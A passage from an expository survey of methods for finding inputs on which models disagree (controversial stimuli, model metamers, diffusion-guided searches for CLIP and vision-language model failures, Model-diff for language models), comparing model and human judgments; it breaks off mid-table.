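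Wang and Simoncelli compared the mean squared error with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. They added noise to ten photographs at ten levels, and for each noisy image they computed one pair of images with equal mean squared error and another with equal SSIM. Five observers, one of them an author, chose the better-looking image of each pair. At low noise levels they could only guess. As the noise increased, the pairs with equal mean squared error became much easier to tell apart than the pairs with equal SSIM, so SSIM did better. SSIM also failed at high noise levels, where images with equal SSIM had visibly different faults and the observers disagreed about which looked worse.

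A difference that people can see refutes the model even if the search stopped at a local maximum, but failing to find one proves little, because a better search might have found it.

*I Am Going MAD* (2020) adapts the method to classifiers. It searches a large unlabelled collection for the images on which the classifiers disagree most strongly, rather than altering images.

### Why ordinary images may not single out the right model

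Accurate classifiers have to agree on most ordinary test images, so these images rarely show which classifier is more like people. Collecting more of them may not help much. Avitan and Golan (2025) found this in simulations where they knew which model was correct (*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*).

Avitan and Golan began with 4.5 million judgments in which people picked the odd one out of three photographs. For each of 20 vision models, they fitted a linear transformation that made distances between the model's representations predict these choices as well as possible. One model then generated artificial answers, with as much random variation as there is between people. Avitan and Golan refitted all 20 models from scratch to these answers and checked whether the model that had generated them best predicted new artificial answers.

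With 4.2 million training answers, the model that had generated them ranked first less than 80 percent of the time. With 100,000 answers, closer to the size of a typical experiment, it ranked first less than half the time. Chance was 5 percent. The mistakes were also systematic, since one model often ranked first on answers that another had generated.

This happens largely because the fitted transformation changes which images a model represents as similar. Models that it changed a lot were the hardest to identify. Less flexible fitting made the right model easier to identify, but all the models then predicted human choices less well.

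The percentages don't apply to experiments that compare a classifier's labels directly with people's, without any fitting, but they show that even a huge amount of ordinary data can fail to settle the question. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing inputs on which the models disagree. A 2026 review by Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, announced in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), connects such methods to the statistical theory of designing informative experiments.

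### Two confident labels that cannot both be right

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced the version of the idea that later studies of classifiers build on. A controversial stimulus is an input to which two models give clearly different answers. To find an image that model A labels as a 7 and model B as a 3, one can maximise the score

c(x) = min{p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x)}

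where p_A(7 | x) is the probability that A gives to the label 7 for image x. Taking the minimum ensures that both models are confident. If A gives 0.95 to the 7 and B gives only 0.40 to the 3, the score is 0.40. An average would be 0.68, which would reward an image that only one model labels confidently.

The models in the 2020 experiments rated each digit separately, so they could detect two digits in one image or none. Golan and his co-authors therefore used a stricter score:

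c(x) = min{p_A(7 | x), 1 − p_A(3 | x), p_B(3 | x), 1 − p_B(7 | x)}

A high score now means that A detects a 7 but no 3, and B detects a 3 but no 7. At least one model must then be wrong. B is wrong if the image shows only a 7, A is wrong if it shows only a 3, and both are wrong if it shows both digits or neither. The search therefore doesn't need the correct label, which people supply afterwards.

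The main advantage of controversial stimuli over adversarial examples is that they can reveal errors however far the search takes them from any photograph. Adversarial examples clearly reveal errors only while the distortion is small.

Golan and colleagues started each search from random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise the score. Any recognisable shape in the result must then come from the models. A search that started from a picture of an 8 could leave traces of the 8 in the image even if neither model responded to them. A search can fail, for example if both models have exactly the same boundary between 3s and 7s.

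### Digits and small photographs in 2020

The first experiment compared nine models trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Most were discriminative, meaning they had learned only to assign labels to images. Others were generative, meaning they had learned what images of each digit look like and chose the digit that best accounted for the image. The most elaborate generative model, analysis by synthesis, uses a separate network for each digit to reproduce the image.

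Golan and colleagues selected 20 images for each of the 36 possible pairs of nine models, or 720 in total, and added 100 ordinary test digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each image, from 0 to 100 percent. Each model's score was the correlation between its ratings and a person's, averaged over people.

When both models in a pair were ordinary discriminative networks, the images usually looked meaningless to people, so both models were wrong. This was true even for a network also trained on scrambled digits, letters and pieces of photographs as examples of non-digits. When a discriminative network was paired with a generative model, the image almost always showed a recognisable digit, the one that the generative model had detected.

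Analysis by synthesis predicted the ratings best overall. The second best was a much simpler generative model that compares an image's pixels with those of the training images of each digit. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did.

On the 100 ordinary digits, by contrast, analysis by synthesis did worse than every discriminative model, so an experiment with only ordinary digits would have supported the opposite conclusion.

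Golan and his co-authors also checked whether having a separate network for each digit explains the advantage of analysis by synthesis. They trained ten discriminative networks, one for each digit, and the resulting images were no more recognisable. They did not test this model in the full experiment with people, but the difference is obvious in the published images.

The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It included 420 images synthesized from the 21 possible pairs of seven models, along with 60 ordinary photographs. Thirty people judged these images, and another 30 judged a new set of synthesized images. The two groups' results were almost identical.

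The best model in this experiment was a hybrid trained both to classify images and to estimate how likely an image is to occur. It has the same design as one of the discriminative networks, which did clearly worse. This comparison is the best evidence that generative training helps, although the hybrid, unlike the other network, also adjusts each image slightly before classifying it.

However, on the synthesized images alone, the hybrid was not significantly better than two adversarially trained networks. The simple pixel-based generative model came second on digits but last on photographs. The instructions also told participants that every image contained hints of at least one of the ten classes, which may have led them to see objects in images that would otherwise have looked meaningless.

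In *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, a Zuckerman Institute interview about the 2026 review, Kriegeskorte says the results suggest that human vision combines fast discriminative recognition with generative computations. That is plausible, but the experiments tested only a few models of each kind, on digits and tiny photographs. They provide stronger evidence that ordinary discriminative networks fail on images built to make classifiers disagree.

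### Searching through an image generator

When Golan and colleagues built images on which two adversarially trained networks disagreed, people often could not recognise anything in them. Such images reveal errors, but not very informative ones, because a classifier is trained to tell lions from race cars, not lions from meaningless patterns. Testing whether it places the boundary between two kinds of object where people do requires images in which people can recognise something.

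Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore searched among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures similar to those in ImageNet. Its input is a list of 128 random numbers and a setting for each class. Each search involved two classifiers and two classes, for example "lion" for classifier A and "race car" for classifier B, and repeated these steps:

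1. Draw 22 lists of 130 numbers. In each list, 128 numbers are the generator's random input and two set the mixture of the two classes.
2. Generate an image from each list and pass it to both classifiers.
3. Compute L = −log p_A(lion | x) − log p_B(race car | x) for each image. L approaches zero only if both probabilities approach 1.
4. Shift the distribution from which the lists come towards those with the lowest L, and return to the first step, for up to 500 rounds.

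The search needs only the classifiers' probabilities, not their derivatives, so it would work on a commercial classifier that returns probabilities over the internet. It also avoids a known problem with testing robust networks, some of which resist attacks only because their derivatives are misleading.

All four classifiers had been adversarially trained on ImageNet, with distortions that changed each colour value by at most 4 of 255 steps. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks, while ViT-B/16 and Swin-L are transformers. Reznik and co-authors combined each of the six possible pairs of classifiers with 56 ordered pairs of classes, drawn from four animals and four vehicles. They kept the three most controversial images for each combination, 1,008 in total.

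Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, so each image had ten judges. They chose between the two target classes and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. A model's prediction was whichever of the two classes it scored higher.

### Robust classifiers at chance level

On the images that targeted them, all four classifiers predicted people's choices about as well as a coin toss would.

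| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack | Agreement with people on images targeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |

A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine people who saw the image 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time, so the images were not simply too ambiguous. Even when all ten people chose the same class, one of the two targeted classifiers always chose a different one, and the classifiers agreed with the people on only 45.3 to 54.5 percent of these images.

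Reznik and colleagues also used a score that accounts for confidence. It runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when a model's preference is strong on images where people are certain and agree with the model. ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L 0.15, both significantly above zero, while the two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero. The convolutional networks therefore had a weak tendency to be more confident when they matched people.

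### Why selection pushes the targeted models towards 50 percent

One could object that the selection of images produces the result. The two targeted classifiers always prefer opposite classes, and people have to choose one of those classes, so every answer agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers. Their rates of agreement with people therefore add up to 100 percent, and the average over the four classifiers has to be 50 percent, as it is in the table. The same applies to the images on which all ten people agreed.

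Scores on images where two classifiers disagree show which classifier makes more errors, but not how common errors are. Suppose two classifiers each match people's judgments on 95 of 100 images and make their five errors on different images. They disagree on ten images, and each is right on five of those. Both therefore score 50 percent on the disputed images, although both are right on 95 percent of all the images. If one classifier made one error and the other nine, again on different images, they would score 90 and 10 percent on the disputed images.

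The individual scores could still vary. To show this, Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the classifiers, with a realistic amount of random variation. That classifier agreed with the simulated people 85.5 to 87.9 percent of the time on the images targeting it. In the real experiment, a classifier with human-like preferences would have stood out in the same way, and the other three would have averaged about 38 percent, but no classifier stood out. The four classifiers are about equally far from people on these images, and each makes many clear errors. However, 50 percent is not an estimate of how often they fail in general.

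### Classifiers that the search did not target

Classifiers not used in the search give a better estimate, because nothing forces them to be wrong on half the images. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 64.6 to 72.0 percent of the images made for pairs of the other three.

Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 more adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers on all 1,008 images, excluding close relatives of the original models, such as smaller versions of them. On average, the 17 classifiers agreed with individual people on 67.3 percent of judgments, and the best reached 73.2 percent, while two people agreed with each other on 81.3 percent. The arithmetic alone therefore does not explain the mismatch between classifiers and people.

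However, the gap of 14 percentage points applies only to an unusual set of images. The search selected images that mislead robust classifiers, and other robust classifiers may share some of these weaknesses because they were trained on the same photographs in a similar way. Measuring the gap on a control set of BigGAN images, chosen without regard to any classifier's answers, would show how much of it comes from the selection.

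No one can run the same search on a person. If they could, it might find images that one person labels differently from everyone else. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is a good reason to compare people with models that the search did not target.

The 17 classifiers agreed with one another on only 67.2 percent of the images, about as often as they agreed with people. They would agree with one another more often if they shared a single non-human way of labelling these images, so many of their errors must be specific to individual models.

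Among the 17 classifiers, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with size, accuracy on ordinary photographs or accuracy under attack, although a sample of 17 could easily miss a moderate relationship. The likely reason robustness made no noticeable difference is that adversarial training directly controls a network's labels only within a small distance of the training photographs. The principal distortions showed that it changes the local geometry there.

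All the classifiers in the study were trained to resist the same kind of distortion, so training against other kinds might give different results. They also came from different research groups with different training procedures, so differences between them can't be attributed to architecture. The study used only one copy of each classifier, so some errors may come from that copy's random starting weights.

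The most important gap for finding systematic failures is that nobody has yet described what the many misjudged images have in common, such as colour, background or the shape of a part. Reznik and colleagues have published the images, the models' outputs and people's answers, so others can look for such patterns.

### Images that one model treats as equivalent

A different kind of test uses metamers and needs only one model. *MAME* defines metamers as inputs that differ physically but that a system processes as equivalent. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created metamers for individual layers of networks. Feather was also first author on the later paper on principal distortions.

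The procedure starts with a photograph and an image of random noise. A program changes the noise until a chosen layer of the network responds to it almost exactly as it does to the photograph. Every later layer then also responds almost identically to the two images, and the network gives them the same label. If people are insensitive to the same differences as the network, they should also recognise the object in the altered noise.

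Participants assigned each image to one of 16 classes. They recognised metamers made from early layers, which looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell for deeper layers and was close to chance at the deepest, where many metamers looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, and networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results.

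These findings extend the earlier results on VGG16, whose deep layers hardly responded to some small distortions that people saw easily. Metamers show that deep layers can also be insensitive to changes large enough to make the object completely unrecognisable.

Training on Stylized ImageNet did not make metamers easier to recognise. Adversarial training did, but people still recognised metamers from deep layers less well than ordinary photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks equally well, but the metamers of one were much easier to recognise. Like the study of controversial images, these results suggest that resistance to small distortions is a poor guide to human-like recognition.

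In both studies, many failures were also specific to individual models. Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers of a standard network's deep layers, and people tended to recognise the metamers that other networks recognised. A second network could therefore provide a quick first check before an experiment with people.

Passing the metamer test means little by itself. A model that copied its input would pass, because its only metamers would be exact copies of the photograph. The test reveals changes that a model wrongly ignores, but it doesn't show whether the model reacts to changes it should ignore, such as the tiny distortions in adversarial examples.

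## Disagreement images made with a diffusion model: errors of zero-shot CLIP

In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) sought failures that are easier to describe than those in Reznik and colleagues' images. They generated realistic pictures on which two classifiers disagree, looked for a pattern in them, and then searched for real photographs that cause the same error.

### Searching the inputs of an image generator

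One could look for such a picture by changing the pixels of a photograph to raise one classifier's confidence in a class and lower the other's. This usually produces an adversarial example, because faint noise can change the output without changing what the photograph shows. Augustin and colleagues illustrate the problem by plotting how each pixel in a photograph of a house finch affects a classifier's confidence in the label "gold finch". The plot was mostly noise that did not follow the bird's outline.

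Augustin and colleagues therefore changed the inputs of an image generator, Stable Diffusion, instead of the pixels. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from images. It starts from random noise and removes some at each step, guided by a text prompt, until a picture remains. In the version they used, only the starting noise is random, so the picture x is a fixed function of that noise and the numbers that encode the prompt. This makes it possible to calculate how a small change to either would affect a classifier.

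For a class y and two classifiers A and B, the search maximises

c(x) = p_A(y | x) − p_B(y | x)

It works as follows:

1. Draw random starting noise and encode the prompt "a photograph of a", followed by the name of the class.
2. Remove the noise in 25 steps to produce a picture.
3. Cut 16 random crops from the picture, add a little noise to each, and average the score over them.
4. Calculate how the score depends on the starting noise and the encoded prompt, adjust both to raise it, and return to the second step, for 15 rounds in total.

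The encoded prompt can change from step to step and doesn't have to match any words, so the search can find pictures that nobody would have thought to ask for.

The pictures stay realistic mainly because the generator has learned to remove patterns that do not belong in a natural image. The crops and added noise also help by weakening patterns that work only at exact pixel positions. But a diffusion model does not guarantee realism. A more direct method adds the classifier's derivatives to the unfinished picture at every step. *DocVCE* (2025), which works with images of documents, reports that this generally produces adversarial examples. In *NatADiff* (2025), stronger steering by a classifier made the pictures less varied and could make them look less natural.

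The score is less strict than the one for controversial stimuli, which requires each classifier to be confident in a different label. Here B only has to give y a low probability. If A gives y a probability of 0.95 and B gives it 0.02, the score is 0.93, even if B spreads the remaining 0.98 over hundreds of classes. The picture may then show something that belongs to none of the classes, so neither classifier could label it correctly.

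### Three pairs of classifiers

The first experiment compared two copies of ViT-S, a small vision transformer, one with adversarial training and one with standard training. Both usually recognised the object in the generator's first picture. When the search favoured the adversarially trained network, objects kept their shape but gained smooth, cartoon-like surfaces, and the standard network's confidence fell to zero. When it favoured the standard network, the pictures gained texture and the objects changed shape considerably.

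Augustin and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape, as earlier studies had found. The smooth objects still belong to their class, so the standard network is wrong about them. This shows only that the standard network depends more on surface detail than the adversarially trained one, not that it ignores shape.

For their second comparison, Augustin and colleagues used a CLIP model and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. CLIP learns from images and their captions. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and training makes their outputs similar when a caption belongs to an image. CLIP can then classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user provides the class names, and CLIP picks the one whose encoding is most similar to that of the image.

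| CLIP's label | What the generated picture showed |
|---|---|
| Waffle iron | Waffles, without the appliance |
| Steel arch bridge | A stone arch bridge |
| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table |
| Space bar | The words "space bar" in front of outer space |

In each case, the picture matches some of the words in the class name but not the object that the whole name refers to. Augustin and colleagues therefore suspect that CLIP's text encoding causes the errors. ConvNeXt-B cannot make this mistake in the same way, because it learned each class from photographs and never uses the name. Replacing ConvNeXt-B with ViT-B, a vision transformer, led to the same CLIP errors, so they do not depend on the choice of second classifier.

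The differences in the third comparison, between ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, were subtler. ConvNeXt-B labelled empty wine glasses "goblet", while ViT-B labelled them "red wine". Augustin and colleagues count both answers as wrong, although a wine glass is arguably a kind of goblet. For "shower curtain", only ConvNeXt-B recognised colourful curtains and only ViT-B recognised grey ones. These observations come from a few pictures per class, and no one checked them on real photographs, so they are better treated as hypotheses.

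### Looking for the same errors in real photographs

To check whether the CLIP errors also occur outside generated images, Augustin and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned web images. Their search queries described the suspected failures, such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table".

The search found many photographs that confirmed the errors for "steel arch bridge" and "wooden spoon". CLIP also misclassified photographs of waffles, but ConvNeXt-B misclassified some kinds of waffle too, probably because waffles often appear in ImageNet's photographs of waffle irons. The same association could explain part of CLIP's error, since captioned photographs of waffle irons probably show waffles too. For "space bar", only a few of the images fitted the description.

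The photographs prove that CLIP makes these errors on real images and that one can describe when they occur, but they do not show how often CLIP makes them. Augustin and colleagues report no error rate for a random sample of waffles or spoons. The search tool also ranks images by CLIP similarity, so its results may over-represent photographs that CLIP matches strongly to the words in the query.

The bridge error is the only one with a reported frequency. ImageNet has a separate class for viaducts, which includes stone arch bridges, and CLIP labelled 14 percent of the viaducts in the standard test set "steel arch bridge". With 50 test photographs per class, that is seven errors, which lower the accuracy on all 50,000 test images by 0.014 percentage points. An overall score would therefore not reveal the problem.

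The bridges are also the clearest error, because a correct label was available. ImageNet has no class for waffles or for spoons in general, so a classifier that must choose one of the 1,000 classes cannot label these images correctly, and the error is its high confidence. This matters if someone uses the classifier to search a photo collection for waffle irons, but it does not affect accuracy on ImageNet.

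Augustin and colleagues used the generator to alter misclassified photographs of bridges until CLIP labelled them "viaduct", while keeping the background as similar as possible. The alterations mainly changed the shape of the arch. CLIP therefore seems to separate the two classes by the shape of the arch rather than the material, even though the word "steel" refers to the material.

### Testing a suspected cause by editing images

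Finding more photographs with the same error does not prove what causes it. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) include a test for causes in *MODELDIFF*, their method for comparing two ways of training a model. They train many networks in each way so that differences due to the random seed average out. (Model-diff, a method for language models, has a similar name but works differently.)

Their method starts with the training data. For each test image, they estimate how strongly each training image influences the prediction, by training networks on many random subsets of the data. This gives one list of influences for each way of training, θ₁ and θ₂, which they scale to length 1. They then remove the part of θ₁ that the two lists share:

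r = θ₁ − (θ₁ᵀθ₂) θ₂

For example, suppose three training images have influences of 0.6, 0.8 and 0 under the first way of training and 1, 0 and 0 under the second. Then r is (0, 0.8, 0), so the second training image matters only under the first way of training. Principal component analysis finds patterns in r that recur across many test images. A person looks at the test images that fit a pattern best, guesses what feature they share, and adds that feature to other images.

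In one case, Shah and colleagues compared animal classifiers trained with and without data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the training images). One pattern corresponded to images of spiders on webs. Laying a faint web over random images raised the average confidence in "spider" by 11 percentage points in the networks trained with augmentation, but by only 1 point in the others. (Elsewhere the paper gives the 11-point increase as 13 or 15 points.) The networks trained with augmentation relied more on webs but were also more accurate overall, at 89 percent compared with 81.

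Another comparison was between bird classifiers trained from scratch and ones pretrained on ImageNet. A yellow square raised the confidence in "landbird" by up to 12 points in the networks trained from scratch and slightly lowered it in the pretrained ones. Human faces in the background raised it by up to 4 points, but only in the pretrained networks.

Unlike the CLIP photographs, these edits test a specific cause and measure the size of its effect. The method can also find differences between the two kinds of network on images they label the same, which a search for disagreement misses. But it requires training many networks and only finds features that occur in the test set. DiG-IN works with two trained classifiers and can find failures for which there are no test images.

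### Do the CLIP errors persist?

The matching test for CLIP is to keep the photographs and change the class names. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports this test on OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Accuracy on the class "canoe" reached 100 percent when the name was "kayak", although ImageNet has no kayak class. Changing "coffee maker" to "coffeepot" improved accuracy both on that class and on "espresso machine", whose name stayed the same. Only the text changed, so the text must have caused those errors. This makes the same explanation more plausible for waffle irons and wooden spoons, which the experiment does not cover.

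Kumar, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Compound Nouns?*, tested names made of two nouns more directly. For each of 400 compound nouns, a model had to choose between a picture of the object and pictures of the two separate nouns. For "lab coat", one of the wrong pictures shows a lab. People were right 96 percent of the time, the original CLIP 78 percent and OpenCLIP 84 percent. Guessing would give 33 percent. Reversing the order of the nouns reduced CLIP's accuracy to 41 percent, so CLIP does not treat a name as an unordered set of words. Describing the object in several example captions raised CLIP's accuracy from 78 to 86.5 percent, which suggests that part of the problem is a lack of context.

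Larger CLIP models have the same kind of weakness. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) split the image representations of four sizes of CLIP into thousands of components and estimated how much each component contributes to a match with a given text. They found hundreds of components that contribute a lot but do not fit the meaning of the text, many of them linked to compound nouns, words with several meanings, or writing in the image.

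*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports two more failures. CLIP often labels fruit of an unusual colour as a class that matches the colour. On a collection of species labelled with their scientific names, its accuracy was only 3 percent, because the text encoder has not learned the names.

Later and larger CLIP models therefore still make the kind of error that Augustin and colleagues found. None of these studies repeats the tests with waffles, spoons and viaducts, so the 14 percent figure may not hold for newer versions.

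### Newer models that answer questions about images

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, adapted their method to vision-language models. They looked for images in which a model claims to see an object that is not there. The search changes the generator's input to minimise

L = −log p("Yes" | x) − log(1 − p_det(x))

Here p("Yes" | x) is the probability that the model answers yes when asked whether it can see the object, and p_det(x) is a separate object detector's confidence that the object is present. Without the second term, the generator could simply draw the object.

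The generated images are used only to search for real ones. For each of 380 objects, the program generated 50 images and retrieved the 20 real images most similar to each. It kept the real images that the model misclassified, retrieved 50 more images similar to each of these, and grouped those that the model also misclassified, which is a stricter check than finding a few matching photographs.

Across three models, the program found more than 19,000 groups containing 950,000 images. PaliGemma detected leopards in pictures of beads, and another model detected a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs, orange leaves and bare feet. Unoptimised queries written by a language model found fewer than half as many images for PaliGemma (99,300 compared with 221,700) and were closer to obvious associations, such as waterfalls for "dam". Of the 3,800 images found for PaliGemma that people checked, 5.2 percent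 contained the object, 7.8 percent were unclear and about 87 percent were clear errors.

Many of the errors were specific to one model. On average, the images fooled the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B 18 percent of the time and Llama 3.2-VL 11 percent. Of two models that differed only in their image encoder, the one with CLIP was fooled by 60 percent of the images and the one with SigLIP, a later encoder, by 43 percent. But the SigLIP version also answered yes less often when the object was present (77 percent compared with 83), so part of its advantage comes from a general tendency to answer yes less often.

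Two people checked the most difficult images, which then became a benchmark. GPT-4o mini, which was not used to select them, still identified the missing object as present in 23 percent of them.

Generated images can also show that a classifier uses the wrong cue. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) altered portraits until a hair-colour classifier's prediction changed. Some portraits of blond women became portraits of blond men, which showed that the classifier relied partly on sex. A person or another model then corrected the labels of such images, and retraining on them reduced the classifier's reliance on the wrong cue.

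*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026), the most recent of these studies, changes the image and the question together. A model's answer may change because the edit changed the correct answer, so an automated judge checks whether the original answer still applies. The judge confirmed 81.7 percent of the apparent failures. Duan and colleagues also test each change separately to find failures that only the combination causes. They found 112 to 250 such failures per 1,000 combined tests on Qwen3-VL, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

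This study shows that small edits to realistic images still cause errors in fairly recent models, but unlike DASH, it does not group the errors into types. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026.

### Failures that the generator cannot draw

A search with an image generator can only find failures on images that the generator can produce. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge this in *DiG-IN*. In one failed edit, they tried to turn the animal in a photograph into a Clumber, a breed of spaniel, but Stable Diffusion did not connect the word with a dog and drew a person. The optimisation could not correct this. If a search finds no disagreement, the classifiers may agree, or the generator may be unable to draw the images on which they differ.

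In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bohacek, Fel and colleagues measured such gaps in four generators, including two versions of Stable Diffusion. They generated images from the captions of real images and compared how strongly 32,000 visual concepts appeared in the two sets. Bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents were among the concepts that appeared too rarely in the generated images. A search with one of these generators could easily miss a classifier's failures on nearly blank pages. *FineGRAIN* (2025) lists 27 kinds of failure in five generators, including errors in depicting short texts, social interactions and people in motion.

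Generators also produce some things too often, which can make an error look more important than it is. Bohacek and colleagues give wooden backgrounds as one example. Their overproduction may have helped the search find the spoon on a wooden table, although the error also occurs on real photographs.

The version of Stable Diffusion in *DiG-IN* also encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder. If the generator and the classifier both associate "steel arch bridge" with the same wrong kind of bridge, the first picture may already show that kind. The search may therefore be unusually good at finding errors that come from class names, so we can't conclude that these are CLIP's most common errors.

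Gaps that the generator shares with the tested model are more worrying when they hide errors. If a generator cannot draw four objects in a row and a vision-language model cannot count them, the generator will not produce the picture that would expose the model's error. *AMVICC* (2026) describes a way to look for such overlaps by asking generators to draw the concepts on which vision-language models are tested. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, avoid the generator's gaps by using existing images. They train a second model to ask questions about these images that the tested model will answer wrongly, but this method can only find failures on images in the collection.

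## Comparing language models by the texts on which they differ

The methods based on derivatives start from a distortion small enough for a linear approximation to hold. A photograph can change that slightly, by a fraction of a brightness step, but written text cannot, because any edit changes at least one character. Choosing inputs on which two models disagree does not require small changes, and researchers have adapted that idea to text in several ways.

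### Derivatives exist, but not for words

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The rest of the network computes with these numbers, so one can differentiate its output with respect to an embedding. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses these derivatives to measure how much each token influences the model's prediction.

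A direction is hard to turn back into text. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with "cat" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), and the model is most sensitive to the second number. Adding 0.01 to that number turns "cat" into (1, 0.01), which isn't the embedding of any word. The nearest other word, "dog", is more than a hundred times as far from "cat" as this distorted embedding is, and it also differs in the first number. The derivative at "cat" may therefore be a poor predictor of what the model does at "dog".

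One can also read a direction as a list of words. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a Jacobian of models with 3 to 70 billion parameters for the text "The bridge out of Marin is the". The main output directions correspond to words about bridges and local geography, especially the Golden Gate Bridge. These words suggest what the model associates with the text, but the method doesn't produce an altered sentence for people to judge.

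Comparing two language models is even harder because their embeddings can differ in size. Two image classifiers can receive the same distorted pixels, but GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per embedding and GPT-2 medium has 1,024. A direction in one model's embedding space therefore doesn't exist in the other's, so the ratio of their sensitivities to it is undefined.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses derivatives averaged over many texts to find, for each token, the direction in a hidden layer that most strongly promotes that token. It then compares how these directions are arranged relative to one another in different models, and reports that the arrangements in language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. This comparison can show that two models are similar on average, but it does not produce a text on which they differ.

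### Fisher-IRG: sensitivity to meaning and to wording

In *Fisher-IRG*, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) apply Fisher information to one model at a time. They look for directions in a hidden layer to which the model is more sensitive when the meaning of a sentence changes than when only the wording does.

They start from 1,800 base sentences, each with 10 paraphrases and 64 variants that differ in meaning. In one base sentence, a doctor examines a patient and prescribes antibiotics. One paraphrase replaces "doctor" with "physician" and reverses the order of the clauses. One of the 64 variants replaces the doctor with a nurse and the antibiotics with pain medication.

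Their Fisher matrix F measures how strongly the probabilities of the next token respond to small changes in the hidden representation. As with a classifier's class probabilities, there is no need to assume any noise. Tanvir and Zhong average F over the paraphrases to get F_same and over the other variants to get F_diff, and then solve

F_diff v = λ (F_same + εI) v

Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of equation to compare two models on one input, while here it compares two groups of sentences in one model. The small constant ε keeps the ratio finite when a direction has no effect on the model. In most tests, Tanvir and Zhong keep the 16 directions with the largest λ.

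They tested three vision models and seven language models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. In one test, they replaced the part of a sentence's representation that lies along the 16 directions with the same part from another sentence. The language models' predictions hardly changed when the other sentence was a paraphrase (average Kullback–Leibler divergence 0.003), but changed much more when it had a different meaning (3.79). Replacing the rest of the representation instead still gave a divergence of 2.04, so the 16 directions carry much of the meaning but far from all of it. The test used only three groups of sentences for each language model.

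A larger test gave a more modest result. For each base sentence, Tanvir and Zhong checked whether a new paraphrase was closer to it than five sentences with different meanings were. The paraphrase was closer 87.3 percent of the time with the full representation and 88.5 percent with only the 16 directions. An earlier method, based on how far representations move instead of how predictions change, reached 79.1 percent.

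Fisher-based local geometry therefore works inside language models, but Tanvir and Zhong do not use it to look for failures. A model has a weakness if it reacts strongly to rewording and weakly to a change of meaning. A search for this weakness would examine the directions with the smallest λ, but Tanvir and Zhong keep only those with the largest.

### Model-diff: counting texts by the difference in score

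Instead of altering a given text, one can let each model propose texts and see how the other scores them. Liu, Li and colleagues (December 2024), in *Model-diff*, use the negative log-likelihood (NLL) as the score. This is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. A low score means that the text is likely under the model. For models A and B, the difference on a text x is

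D(x) = NLL_A(x) − NLL_B(x)

The method works as follows:

1. Choose a range of scores, such as 2 to 4. Texts with very low scores mostly repeat the same few words, so the range leaves them out.
2. Start from random tokens and keep changing them at random, favouring changes that lower A's score.
3. Correct for this preference by estimating how many texts have each score, then drawing from the collected texts so that every text in the range has the same chance.
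4. Score the drawn texts with B and count them by D.
5. Repeat the process with texts that B proposes.
6. Divide each model's counts by the number of its drawn texts that both models score within the range.

The last step puts the counts on the same scale by dividing each by the number of texts in the range for both models. Suppose A proposes 100 texts, of which 80 are in the range for both models and 60 are less likely under B than under A. B proposes 300 texts, of which 200 are in the range for both and 150 are less likely under A than under B. The scaled counts are equal, since 60/80 and 150/200 are both 0.75.

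Liu and colleagues first tried the method on two small networks that had learned to produce eight-digit sequences whose digits add up to a multiple of 30. There are only 100 million eight-digit sequences, so they could also count all of them. The true ratios (1 : 0.72 : 0.56 : 0.73) were close to the sampled ones in the first row below. They then compared two versions of GPT-2 (2019) and two Llama models (2023). The counts in each row are relative to the first count in that row.

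| Models A and B | Tokens per text | A's texts, less likely under B | A's texts, more likely under B | B's texts, more likely under A | B's texts, less likely under A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digit networks | 8 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
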